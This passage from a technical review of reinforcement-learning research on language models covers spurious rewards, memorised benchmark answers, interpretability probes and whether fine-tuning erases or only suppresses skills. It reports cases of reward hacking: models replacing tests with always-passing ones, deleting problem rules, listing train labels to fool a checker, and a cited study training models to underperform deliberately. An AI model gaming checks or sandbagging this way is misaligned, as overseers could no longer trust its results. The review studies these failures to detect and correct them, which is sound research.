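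Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data, with chains of 5 or 10 operations on whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. Many answers are long decimals, which models rarely get exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually outperformed the original model's best of sixteen attempts. With random rewards, it stayed near its starting level or improved slightly and unsteadily. When they inverted the reward, so that better answers received less, performance quickly collapsed.

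Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only when the model can recall the answers. However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in being long calculations with awkward answers. They note that the model typically gave the tokens in these answers a probability of about 0.5, at which clipping wouldn't favour them. Random rewards might therefore have failed because of these probabilities, whether or not the problems were in the model's training data.

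Chen and colleagues dispute the contamination account using a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Random rewards without clipping raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable. The model also improved with clipping. But Chen and colleagues say both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so the result isn't a clean counterexample. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not improve in the same way. Contamination is therefore probably not enough to produce the gains, but it could still be necessary.

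### Gains without leaked answers

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that contamination isn't necessary. They trained versions of OLMo-2, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on newly generated school-level arithmetic problems. The versions were saved at different points in pretraining and in mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully selected and task-focused text.

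At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. After a little mid-training, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended at 59.0–77.5%. Among twelve versions from mid-training, random rewards produced an average gain of more than 10 points in only three, and in the worst case they lowered accuracy by 11.8 points.

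Mao and colleagues next checked whether the better model improved only because it wrote better answers to learn from. They had each version write a set of answers, assigned random rewards to the answers, and trained both versions on each set. Each row below summarizes 16 runs.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
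| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training version gained more even from answers written by the weaker version. The damage formula depends only on how many answers are right, so it can't explain this difference.

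In one test, they replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instructions to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and write the final number in a set format. After training with random rewards, the best of 32 runs solved 68.5% of real test problems, up from 20.5%. When they also removed the instructions, leaving only random tokens, no run exceeded 23%. The best of 32 runs exaggerates the typical effect, but the contrast is still informative because both conditions had the same number of runs. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

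This training contained no problems to memorize and no information about which answers were right, so it could hardly have taught the model arithmetic. More likely, the model could already do much of the arithmetic but rarely produced a usable answer, and some runs happened to strengthen a habit that helped. Mao and colleagues say the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of generating answers.

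Despite these results, contamination may still have been important for Qwen on MATH-500, because a habit such as finishing the working and stating the answer clearly would help a model both to reason and to recall memorized answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the original gains unresolved.

### Looking for recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieves memorized answers. They compared the original model with the version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They put questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards in a "leakage" group, and questions it got right both times in a "stable" group. Calling the first group "leakage" assumes what the study set out to show, since a model can start getting a question right for reasons other than memory.

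They first measured perplexity, which describes how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. For an answer of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln P(token))

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

When Qwen was trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problem, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues call Qwen's pattern the Perplexity Paradox, and conclude that the model became less coherent on the prompt as it formed a direct link from problem to answer.

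The lower answer perplexity suggests recall, because it was measured without any written working. The model also became better at completing truncated MATH-500 problems from the leakage group, but not those from LiveMathBench. The higher perplexity on the problem text is weak evidence about reasoning, since a model doesn't have to predict a problem's wording to solve it. Perplexity was tracked only under incorrect rewards, so we don't know whether clean RL would produce the same pattern.

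### Path patching and the logit lens

This language model processes text through 28 layers. In each layer, attention heads and an MLP block add their outputs to the residual stream, a running list of numbers. Earlier research suggests that the MLPs store much of a model's knowledge.

*Patching* means copying internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes; path patching, strictly speaking, copies it along particular connections between components. Yan and colleagues copied the trained model's activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy improvement transferred. Copying MLP activity transferred more of the improvement than copying attention activity did. The effect was high from the early layers up to layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no comparable effect.

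The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows what token the model would predict if it stopped there. Yan and colleagues sampled two responses to a MATH-500 problem whose answer is 4. In the response that ended in "4", an early signal appeared at layer 19, weakened at layers 21–22, and became a strong prediction of "4" at layer 23. In the response that ended in "3", the MLPs in layers 23–25 still pushed towards "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker.

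In the proposed mechanism, layers 18–20 (the functional anchor) trigger the retrieval of a memorized answer, and the layers from 21 onwards (the structural adapters) reshape the model's internal state to accommodate it. A classifier trained on the residual stream also separated the leakage and stable groups best at layer 20.

The patching result doesn't single out layers 18–20, because earlier layers transferred about as much. The logit lens alone can't distinguish recall from reasoning, because a model that has just worked out "4" in its written solution may also predict "4" in its late layers. The evidence for the adapters is also indirect. Yan and colleagues replaced parts of each MLP with average or random values and measured how much the output changed. The change was greatest around layers 21–22 for two of the three parts, but this shows how much the trained model depends on those parts,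 not how much RL had altered them.

Qwen3-8B, a newer model, showed a similar pattern with the logit lens but not with patching.

### Putting the original layers back

Yan and colleagues next restored the original MLP weights in some layers of the trained model and tested it on the leakage group.

| MLP weights | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in every layer | 98% | 88% |
| Original in layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
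| Original in layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |
| Trained only in layers 21–22 | 80% | 32% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

They conclude that layers 18–20 matter most for retrieval, because restoring them caused the larger drop. But that test restored three layers, while the other restored two. The drop per layer is 4 points versus 3 on MATH-500, and about 5 points in both tests on MinervaMath. Restoring three layers elsewhere in the model would show whether layers 18–20 matter more than others.

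When they kept the trained weights in layers 18–22 and restored the original weights in all the others, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, below the original model's 50%. The five layers that supposedly contain the circuit therefore produced none of the improvement on their own. A supplementary test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B supports the proposal better, since restoring layers 18–20 reduced accuracy on 38 leakage questions from 39.5% to 2.6%.

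Results on the stable questions hardly changed in these tests, which Yan and colleagues interpret as evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on layers 18–20. But the original model had already answered these questions correctly, so one would expect restoring its weights to change little. On LiveMathBench, by contrast, restoring layers affected results on the stable questions more than on the leakage questions, so those layers may also contribute to ordinary problem solving.

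It is also doubtful that MinervaMath is contaminated. In Wu and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of the text. Given the first 80%, it completed 2.94%, compared with 5.00% on LiveMathBench, which both studies treat as clean. Some of the improvement that Yan and colleagues attribute to memory may therefore have had another cause.

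### Did the circuit exist before RL?

The model had almost certainly memorized the answers before reinforcement learning fine-tuning. The original model could already complete half of MATH-500 from partial problems, and neither random nor incorrect rewards could have taught it the right answers. It also solved 78% of the MATH-500 leakage questions in the table above, although Yan and colleagues had selected them as questions it got wrong. How they sampled or prompted the model must have made a considerable difference.

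It is less clear whether the route through layers 18–20 also existed before RL or whether RL created it, because most of the internal measurements come from the trained model. Applying the logit lens to the original model, on runs where it answered these questions correctly, would help settle this. If the same sequence of signals appeared, RL would only have made an existing process more frequent.

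### Does recall bypass reasoning?

Yan and colleagues say that the model recalls memorized answers instead of reasoning. But it apparently still reasoned as well as before on problems it had not memorized. Its accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly after training, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards had been correct, incorrect or random. Recall therefore seems to be a shortcut that exists alongside reasoning and is triggered by familiar problems.

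Even on familiar problems, recall and reasoning are hard to separate. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen partial problems, it often produced a coherent solution along with the answer, perhaps because its pretraining data included worked solutions. A model may have memorized a method and still carry out the steps. One could test this by changing the numbers in a memorized problem. A model that bypasses reasoning should give the old answer, while one that applies a memorized method should get the new one.

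Yan and colleagues also tried to control recall directly. In each layer, they chose ten MLP neurons that were highly active and tended to promote the tokens of the correct answer, then multiplied their activity by a constant. At layer 18, reducing the activity lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and increasing it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Scaling the neurons had no consistent effect on clean problems. The accuracy changes at layer 18 are small, and in the more detailed results, several layers outside the proposed circuit also showed swings of ten points or more.

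A more selective version of the intervention halved the activity of 50 neurons only when a classifier at layer 19 flagged a question as likely to involve memorized material. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 leakage questions, and the intervention made 19 answers wrong. Accuracy stayed at 21% on LiveMathBench and 30% on AIME 2025, but the classifier never triggered the intervention on those benchmarks, so these results don't show whether suppressing the neurons harms reasoning.

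If the model could solve the 19 affected questions but had been relying on memory, one might expect it to work them out after the intervention. It did not, perhaps because it couldn't solve them or because the intervention also disrupted its reasoning. The other 60 answers remained correct, but we can't tell whether the model reasoned its way to them or still retained enough of the memory to recall them. Yan and colleagues recommend the method for checking whether a correct answer depends on recall, and don't claim that it improves reasoning.

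### Selecting an old shortcut or learning a new one

A random reward is not correlated with any cue, so a model can't learn from it that a particular feature of the prompt pays. If training on random rewards leads a model to recall answers more often, it must be selecting a shortcut that pretraining had already put there. Gradient starvation doesn't apply either, since recall earns no more than reasoning or even guessing. (The format-only reward described earlier is different, because it does favour a particular behaviour.)

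Incorrect rewards threaten a skill more directly than random ones because they penalize right answers. The clearest case is the model whose performance on clean arithmetic collapsed under inverted rewards. Wu and colleagues didn't retrain that model with correct rewards, so it is unclear whether it lost the skill or only learned to avoid right answers.

Training with correct rewards on memorized problems would more closely resemble the planted-cue experiments, because a recalled answer would earn full reward every time. Gradient starvation could then apply. To measure the effect on reasoning, researchers could train one copy of a model on problems it has memorized and another on the same problems with the numbers changed, then test both copies and the original model on new problems.

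## Whether a missing skill can be recovered

One way to test whether a skill is gone is to retrain the model on the task and measure how long the skill takes to return. If it returns after far less training than a model without the skill would need, the earlier training suppressed the skill rather than erasing it.

### Why the test needs a comparison model

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems before RL and 5% afterwards, then climbs back to 60% after 200 steps of retraining. If a similar model that never had the skill needs 10,000 steps to reach 60%, most of what the skill requires must have survived. If that model needs only 220, the retraining may simply have taught the skill again. One can express the difference as a saving:

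saving = 1 − T / T₀

T is the number of steps the model needs to regain the skill, and T₀ is the number a model that never had the skill needs to learn it. T is 98% lower than T₀ in the first case and 9% lower in the second. The skill counts as erased if T is equal to or greater than T₀.

The never-skilled model should resemble the model being tested in everything except the skill. A network with random parameters would be a poor control for a maths model because it would have to learn to read before it could learn any maths. T₀ would then be very large, and the saving would look large even if the tested model had lost its maths skill.

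Probes also need to be tested on a model that never had the skill, because a probe can compute a quantity from other things the model represents. For example, if a model's internal activity represents the numbers 3 and 5 separately, a linear probe can learn to add them and output 8, even if the model never computes the sum. If the probe does equally well on the model that never had the skill, its success isn't evidence of the skill. Even if it does better on the model being studied, researchers still need to change the quantity inside that model and check whether the answer changes to show that the model uses it.

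### Reverse fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of retraining test in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* and called it "reverse fine-tuning". They pretrained transformers with about three million parameters on strings of the letters a, b and c, with tasks that included counting how often a given letter occurs. They then fine-tuned the models to count b, and afterward trained them again to count a.

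They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by giving every string exactly one more b than a, so a model that could already count a's only had to add one. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting b's, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings with this pattern. When 30% did, the model learned to count b's properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. As in several of the RL experiments, a model that was already good at the real task was less likely to rely on the shortcut.

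This shortcut depends on the old skill, because the model has to count a before it can add one. Yet the models soon gave wrong answers when asked to count a, especially if they had rarely counted b in pretraining. Jain and colleagues proposed that the models had kept the ability to count a, and that fine-tuning had added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of it.

To test this, they deleted the neurons that seemed to contribute most to errors in counting a. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old skill and impaired the new one. They used labelled examples to choose the neurons, but removing a few neurons could hardly have taught the model to count. The result is better evidence than a probe would give, because the model itself produced the right answers.

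Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from most of the fine-tuned models. The probes did worse on models that had rarely counted b in pretraining and had been fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

In reverse fine-tuning, the comparison model, which had learned to count b but never a, needed about 4,500 iterations to count a perfectly. Models that had often counted b in pretraining needed 100 to 1,000, or 78–98% fewer. Those that had rarely counted b needed about 3,000, or 33% fewer. The models that had rarely counted b were also the most prone to the shortcut, so the evidence that the skill survived is weakest in the case most relevant to this report. These reductions may be underestimates, though, because the comparison model reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate.

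In another experiment, the skill came back without retraining. The models had learned three symbols that all meant "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. Afterwards, the models could no longer count a when prompted with that symbol, but they counted a perfectly when prompted with either of the others, provided that counting b had been common enough in pretraining. Because the loss depended on the symbol in the prompt, this is a clear case of suppression.

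Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the skill deliberately by training a model to give the number of b's whenever asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the skill about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and faster than models without the skill learned it.

### Removing twists from stories

They then tried the test on more natural text. They pretrained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with prompts that could request features such as a plot twist. They used three methods to try to delete the models' ability to write twists, then trained the models again on stories with twists. The control was a model pretrained on the same kind of data without any twists.

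Two of the methods worked poorly, leaving twists in 31–69% of the stories, so those models started retraining with a much higher share of twists than the control. The third method removed all stories with twists and added the request for a twist to stories that had none, which taught the model to ignore the request. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for two models made with the third method, trained at different learning rates.

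| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, first run | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, second run | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly every percentage in the original table is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests each measurement used only 16 stories. If so, the comparison after 300 steps is 11 or 13 stories against 7. Another language model judged whether each story had a twist and was right 92% of the time, so some of the 12% could be misjudged.

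The training loss is more convincing because the fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell sharply within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the control never reached. The fine-tuned and control models eventually wrote roughly the same number of twists, so testing only at 3,000 steps would have missed the difference.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

The length of training affects whether fine-tuning erases a skill. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained for much longer than in these experiments and found that suppression came first, followed by a deeper loss.

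Luo and colleagues used an artificial language in which a single symbol expands into two others, each of those into two more, and so on through four levels to produce a 16-token sequence. In the main experiment, each symbol had six alternative expansions with the same meaning. They pretrained networks with 12.6 million parameters for a million steps, then fine-tuned them for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only three of the six. The fine-tuning data contained nothing new and no explicit penalty on the omitted expansions.

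The networks soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from 50% to nearly zero. But for orders of magnitude more steps, they still treated deleted and kept expansions of the same symbol as equivalent. They could also use deleted expansions earlier in a sequence to predict what came next. This prediction test avoids the main weakness of probing because the network itself has to use the information. Both abilities eventually declined at about the same time.

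To explain the fast suppression, Luo and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which only the output layer learns. The first update is then proportional to the change in next-token probabilities between the old data and the new. From this they estimate that the time to suppress an expansion at level ℓ grows as

k^(ℓ/2)

where k is the number of expansions kept. With k = 3, suppression at the top level (ℓ = 4) should take about 5.2 times as long as at the bottom (ℓ = 1). The measured curves fit this scaling. However, a linearized version of the full network reproduced the timing only at the bottom level, and they say that why the formula works at higher levels remains an open problem.

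The proposed cause of the slower, deeper loss is random noise in the updates. If every update pushes a parameter in the same direction, the parameter moves about ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. If the pushes are random, it moves only about η√t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for noise. Cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression three times slower and the deeper loss nine times slower. Runs at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, matched both predictions.

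A further test used a training loss that did not push down tokens that were already very improbable. Suppression levelled off, but the internal loss of the skill continued at the same pace, so continued suppression can't have caused it. Pulling the parameters back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of the skill. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, could make it happen sooner.

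### When relearning is misleading

Luo and colleagues also retrained one of these networks on the full language, starting from many points during fine-tuning. When the network had stopped producing the deleted expansions but still represented them, it relearned those at the upper three levels faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. After the slow loss, it relearned only those at the top level faster.

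The fine-tuned network took longer at every point to relearn the bottom level than a new network took to learn it, even when the internal representations were intact. A new network learns these simple expansions almost at once, while the fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression. The definition of erasure used here would therefore count this skill as erased from the start, although it wasn't. When a skill is easy, slow relearning may only measure how strongly the model avoids using it.

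Relearning also became slower while a linear probe was still almost perfectly accurate. The probe did not detect that the deleted expansions were becoming steadily less probable as outputs. When the network was prompted with the first half of a sequence containing deleted expansions, it interpreted them correctly but still completed the sequence almost entirely with kept ones. A prompt can therefore fail to bring out a behaviour even when the underlying knowledge is intact.

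The best evidence of erasure comes from a small bilingual model with 34 million parameters. Luo and colleagues pretrained it on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal ability to tell coherent French from shuffled French declined only after that.

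After 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning, the model recovered French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning French took nearly as long as it did for a model pretrained on English alone. The English-only model is a much better control than a random network because it already knew how to process language. Each pretrained model had only one English-only fine-tuning run, so the exact timing is uncertain, but French-only fine-tuning and an English–Turkish pair gave similar results. When two larger coding models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) were fine-tuned on one formatting style, the stage of quick recovery was distinct from the stage of slow relearning only in some cases.

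### What may be different under RL

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, but RL typically moves parameters much less per step. The steps of about 0.000003 that Miahi and Belilovsky describe are roughly 30 times smaller than those implied by Luo and colleagues' main learning rate of 0.0001. If the same scaling applied, suppression would take about 30 times as many steps and the deeper loss about 1,000 times as many. A short RL run would then be more likely to suppress a skill than to erase it. But this extrapolates far from small networks, and the noise in RL may be different.

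Every batch in supervised training produces some noise, but GRPO groups in which every answer succeeds produce none, so drift could slow once a shortcut always works. If a few answers still fail, they cause irregular updates, which Adam's rescaling can enlarge. This makes it hard to predict whether drift would be faster or slower than expected from the learning rate alone.

Luo and colleagues mainly studied the removal of old options, but a shortcut is also a new behaviour. When they replaced the expansions at one level with new ones, the network temporarily relied less on structure at the higher levels, and relearning that structure was much slower than the initial adjustment. Learning something new may therefore disrupt a skill more than narrowing the training data does.

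Whether a skill is recovered also depends on the retraining method. RL may fail to restore a skill that the model still has if successes are too rare. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a success. Supervised retraining doesn't have this problem. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which trained models by SFT or RL to underperform deliberately, reports that SFT on examples of normal performance quickly restored their abilities.

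### Confining a shortcut to separate parameters

Hu and colleagues instead tried to control where in the model RL stores a shortcut so that they could remove it later. They froze the original model and added two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer. The "retain" adapter was for wanted behaviour and the "forget" adapter for shortcuts. During training, a monitor flagged some of the answers that used shortcuts. Flagged answers updated only the forget adapter, at double strength, while all other answers updated both adapters. After training, they removed the forget adapter.

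They also changed how GRPO calculates advantages by leaving flagged answers out of the group's mean. Suppose a group has five flagged shortcuts and one honest success, all with reward 1, and two honest failures with reward 0. Under standard GRPO, the honest success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. With the new mean, the success gets +1.54 and each failure gets −0.77. If a group has seven flagged shortcuts and one honest failure, the failure gets an advantage of zero instead of −2.65. The retain adapter therefore avoids the penalties that, in theory, could weaken honest reasoning when shortcuts dominate a group.

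The main experiment used the Countdown game of Khalifa and colleagues and Qwen3-8B, after brief supervised training had made the model more likely to cheat. The monitor could detect only one shortcut, replacing the test with one that always passes. It couldn't detect answers that removed the rule about using each number once or changed the problem to an easier one. Hu and colleagues also mixed in ordinary programming problems without a loophole and trained the retain adapter only on these.

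With the forget adapter in place, the trained model replaced the tests in up to 38% of its answers. Removing the adapter reduced the combined rate of all shortcuts to 1.6%, below the 4.7% measured before RL. The model then solved 79.2% of problems in a version of the game without a loophole, up 19 points from 60.2%, although the paper elsewhere gives this gain as roughly 16 points. Most or all of the improvement therefore remained after the adapter was removed.

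The undetected shortcuts didn't appear during this training, possibly because replacing the test already earned the reward. When Hu and colleagues penalized flagged answers instead, the model stopped replacing the test. In about 26% of its answers, it removed the rule about numbers.

Undetected shortcuts did appear when a 135-million-parameter model was trained on six simpler tasks. One task rewarded the model for adding words such as "actually" and "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". Removing the forget adapter greatly reduced both detected and undetected shortcuts, perhaps because the two kinds shared internal features. But the reduction depended on which shortcuts the monitor could detect. In an addition task, when the detected and undetected words were swapped, removing the adapter still left a shortcut rate of about 60%.

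### Does ordinary training keep a shortcut separate?

Hu and colleagues repeated the main experiment without routing, so every answer updated both adapters. After they removed the forget adapter, the model still used shortcuts in about 22% of its answers, although its accuracy on clean problems was as high as with routing. Gradient routing can make a shortcut separable, but ordinary training evidently does not confine it to one adapter.

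The method also can't show whether RL would overwrite the original skill, because the original parameters were frozen, as they are with LoRA.

The plain GRPO results were more worrying, because two of three runs collapsed and average accuracy on clean Countdown problems fell far below that of the starting model. Yet the three models averaged 44.6% on HumanEval, with a standard error of only 0.9 points, compared with 60.5% for the starting model. They used loopholes in about 29% of those answers. If the starting model lost 29% of its answers to loopholes and solved the rest as before, it would score about 43%. Loopholes alone could therefore explain the lower HumanEval score without any loss of programming skill, which makes a general breakdown less likely. Retraining the collapsed models on clean Countdown problems would show whether their Countdown skill had survived too.

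When Hu and colleagues removed the loophole from half of the Countdown prompts and stated this in those prompts, every method reached about the same accuracy on clean problems. The model could then learn to exploit the loophole on some prompts and still improve on the others. Gradient starvation predicts this result, which also fits a parallel shortcut.

Routing doesn't help if the model never practises the intended skill. In a version of a sorting task where the model couldn't easily tell which prompts had the loophole, it attempted the shortcut on all of them. It never practised sorting, so removing the forget adapter could not reveal an improved skill. In two of the six simple tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero after the forget adapter was removed if the retain adapter had not received extra training. The useful behaviour may have been in the forget adapter, or the retain adapter may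 not have worked well alone.

### Other recovery tests after RL

The simplest test is to close the loophole and continue RL. Mishra and colleagues did this by shuffling the answer options, but they did not give the same retraining to a model that had never been able to do the maths, so they could not calculate how much the earlier skill shortened retraining. Wu and Tang observed an early return to honest attempts, but this is weaker evidence of recovery because the model had been using the shortcut for only about ten training steps.

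Closing one loophole can also lead a model to exploit another. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) repeatedly patched loopholes during training and found that exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward itself. A recovery test should therefore measure correct solutions separately from reward.

Pass@k and instructions to solve the problem properly don't change the model's parameters, so neither needs a retraining control.

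Weight interpolation is another possibility. Researchers would test models whose parameters lie between the original θ₀ and the shortcut-trained θ₁:

θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

At α = 0, the model is identical to the original, so the skill must return by then. If it returns at α = 0.9, reversing a small part of the update is enough, which would suggest that the skill was close to usable. If it returns only at α = 0.1, the parameters are mostly back to their original values. Removing an adapter has the same limitation, since it can show where the damage came from but not which skills the damaged model still had.

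### An experiment with a never-skilled control

A direct test of erasure after RL needs a skill that some models lack, so researchers could invent an arithmetic operation with its own notation. They would train one copy of a pretrained model on worked solutions until it solved 60% of new problems, and another copy on the same amount of text in that notation but without solutions. They would then train five versions.

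| Taught the operation? | RL training | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | The skill before RL |
| Yes | Correct answer in every prompt | The effect of the shortcut |
| Yes | No answers in the prompts | The effect of clean RL |
| No | None | The cost of learning the skill from nothing |
| No | Correct answer in every prompt | The cost of learning the skill after learning to copy |

The last version matters because a model that has learned to copy may have to unlearn copying before it can learn anything else. Without this control, an easy skill could look erased, like the bottom level in Luo and colleagues' artificial language.

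After RL, the researchers would retrain the models on the same worked solutions, in the same order and without answers in the prompts. Suppose two of the models learned to copy answers during RL, one that had the skill beforehand and one that never had it. If the first needs 300 examples to return to 60% and the second needs 3,000 to reach it, the first needs 90% fewer examples, and its skill was mostly suppressed. If they need about the same number, the skill was erased.

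A stricter version would retrain the models on only part of the skill. For example, it could train them to do the operation on whole numbers and then test them on fractions. If the model that once had the skill recovered on fractions and the model that never had it didn't, the retraining could not have taught the operation on fractions directly.

A newly taught skill may be more fragile than one acquired over a long pretraining run. Pretraining small models with and without a topic, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists, would reduce this problem but take more compute. A study that needs less compute could start with the hint-copying models that Wang and colleagues trained, which already have clean-RL counterparts. Retraining both, along with the model from before RL, on problems without hints would show how quickly the hint-copying model caught up, but not how long a model that never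 had the skill would take.

Researchers should repeat the test at several points during RL, whichever models they use, because a skill that is only suppressed at first may be lost later, as French was in the bilingual model.

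## Shortcuts observed in released models

Developers rarely publish the pre-RL version of a model, so outside researchers who catch a released model using a shortcut usually can't compare its skill before and after RL. They can still check whether the shortcuts appear on problems the model would otherwise solve or on problems it would otherwise fail, and they can retest the model after closing the loophole.

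### Listing the trains instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short rule that picks out the eastbound trains. Each model answered 1,000 puzzles, once each, at 20 levels of difficulty.

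In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A proper answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The shortcut is to copy the labels and answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". A checker that only compares answers with the labels accepts both.

To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, leave the colours alone, and check the same answer again.

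| Answer | Original puzzle | After train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2 |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Picks out train0, correct | Picks out t1, correct |
| Train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | Picks out train0, correct | Picks out neither train, wrong |

An answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut. Some shortcuts look like rules. For example, GPT-5 once answered that a train is eastbound if it has any of several named cars, but this only lists the cars of the eastbound trains. Renaming exposes this shortcut too, but it would miss a list that described each eastbound train by its colours and lengths, so there may be more shortcuts than the checks detect.

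Unlike the wrong-hint test, renaming only rechecks an answer the model has already written, so it can't show whether the model could have found the rule.

### Do the shortcuts replace rules or failures?

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and in Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, but none in the models they class as trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral. The models produced 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before it answers. The published table gives totals that differ from these by one. GPT-5 Nano produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts.

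They conclude that RLVR-trained models "systematically abandon rule induction", but the rates of genuine solutions suggest a milder conclusion. The table combines their results on the two harder tiers, which have 250 puzzles each, with those from AIML-TUDA's later *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which lists more models.

| Model | Effort | Medium tier: real rule | Medium tier: shortcut | Hard tier: real rule | Hard tier: shortcut |
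|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 26% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Medium | 50% | 6% | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | High | 74% | 9% | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Low | 2% | 11% | 1% | 14% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Medium | 12% | 59% | 3% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Nano | High | 21% | 49% | 4% | 69% |
| o3 Mini | Not stated | 43% | 15% | 10% | 41% |
| o4 Mini | Not stated | 40% | 1% | 14% | 2% |

GPT-5-mini found more real rules and more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort. On the hard puzzles, going from low to high effort raised real rules by 36 percentage points and shortcuts by 24, while answers that were neither fell from 92% to 32%. On average, then, the shortcuts replaced failures, though they may still have prevented some successes. If the model could have found a rule every time it listed the trains, it would have solved 68% of the hard puzzles instead of 44%, so 68% is an upper limit.

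Across all 1,000 puzzles, o3 Mini and o4 Mini found real rules about equally often (62.2% and 61.5%), but o3 Mini took 140 shortcuts and o4 Mini took 6. A model can therefore take many more shortcuts than another without being worse at finding real rules.

The leaderboard only partly supports Helff and colleagues' suggestion that extra reasoning effort helps a model discover shortcuts. GPT-5 Nano took fewer shortcuts at high effort than at medium, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, took 4 at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. A moderate amount of reasoning may be enough for a model to think of listing the trains, while a larger amount may more often lead it to the rule.

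The link to RLVR is also weaker than the first results suggested. Two Olmo 3 models were trained with RLVR but took no shortcuts, and several other reasoning models on the leaderboard, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.7, took none either. Helff and colleagues had to assume which OpenAI models were trained with RLVR. The Ministral models wrote a well-formed rule for only 47–61% of the puzzles, and their other answers couldn't count as shortcuts because an answer that the checker can't parse fails both checks.

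### Longer training and a different checker

The Olmo models allow a closer comparison because Olmo 3.1 32B had the same training as Olmo 3 32B but with longer RLVR. Olmo 3 took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 took 13. The share of puzzles answered with real rules fell from 45% to 38.5%, a net loss of 65 puzzles. Most of the loss was in the easiest tier, where the share fell from 99% to 81%.

Shortcuts can explain at most 13 of those 65 puzzles, and only 2 of the 45 lost in the easiest tier. If the longer training weakened the skill, it did so mainly in some other way. The comparison used one answer per puzzle and one model of each kind, so a difference in how the researchers ran the two models could also explain the losses.

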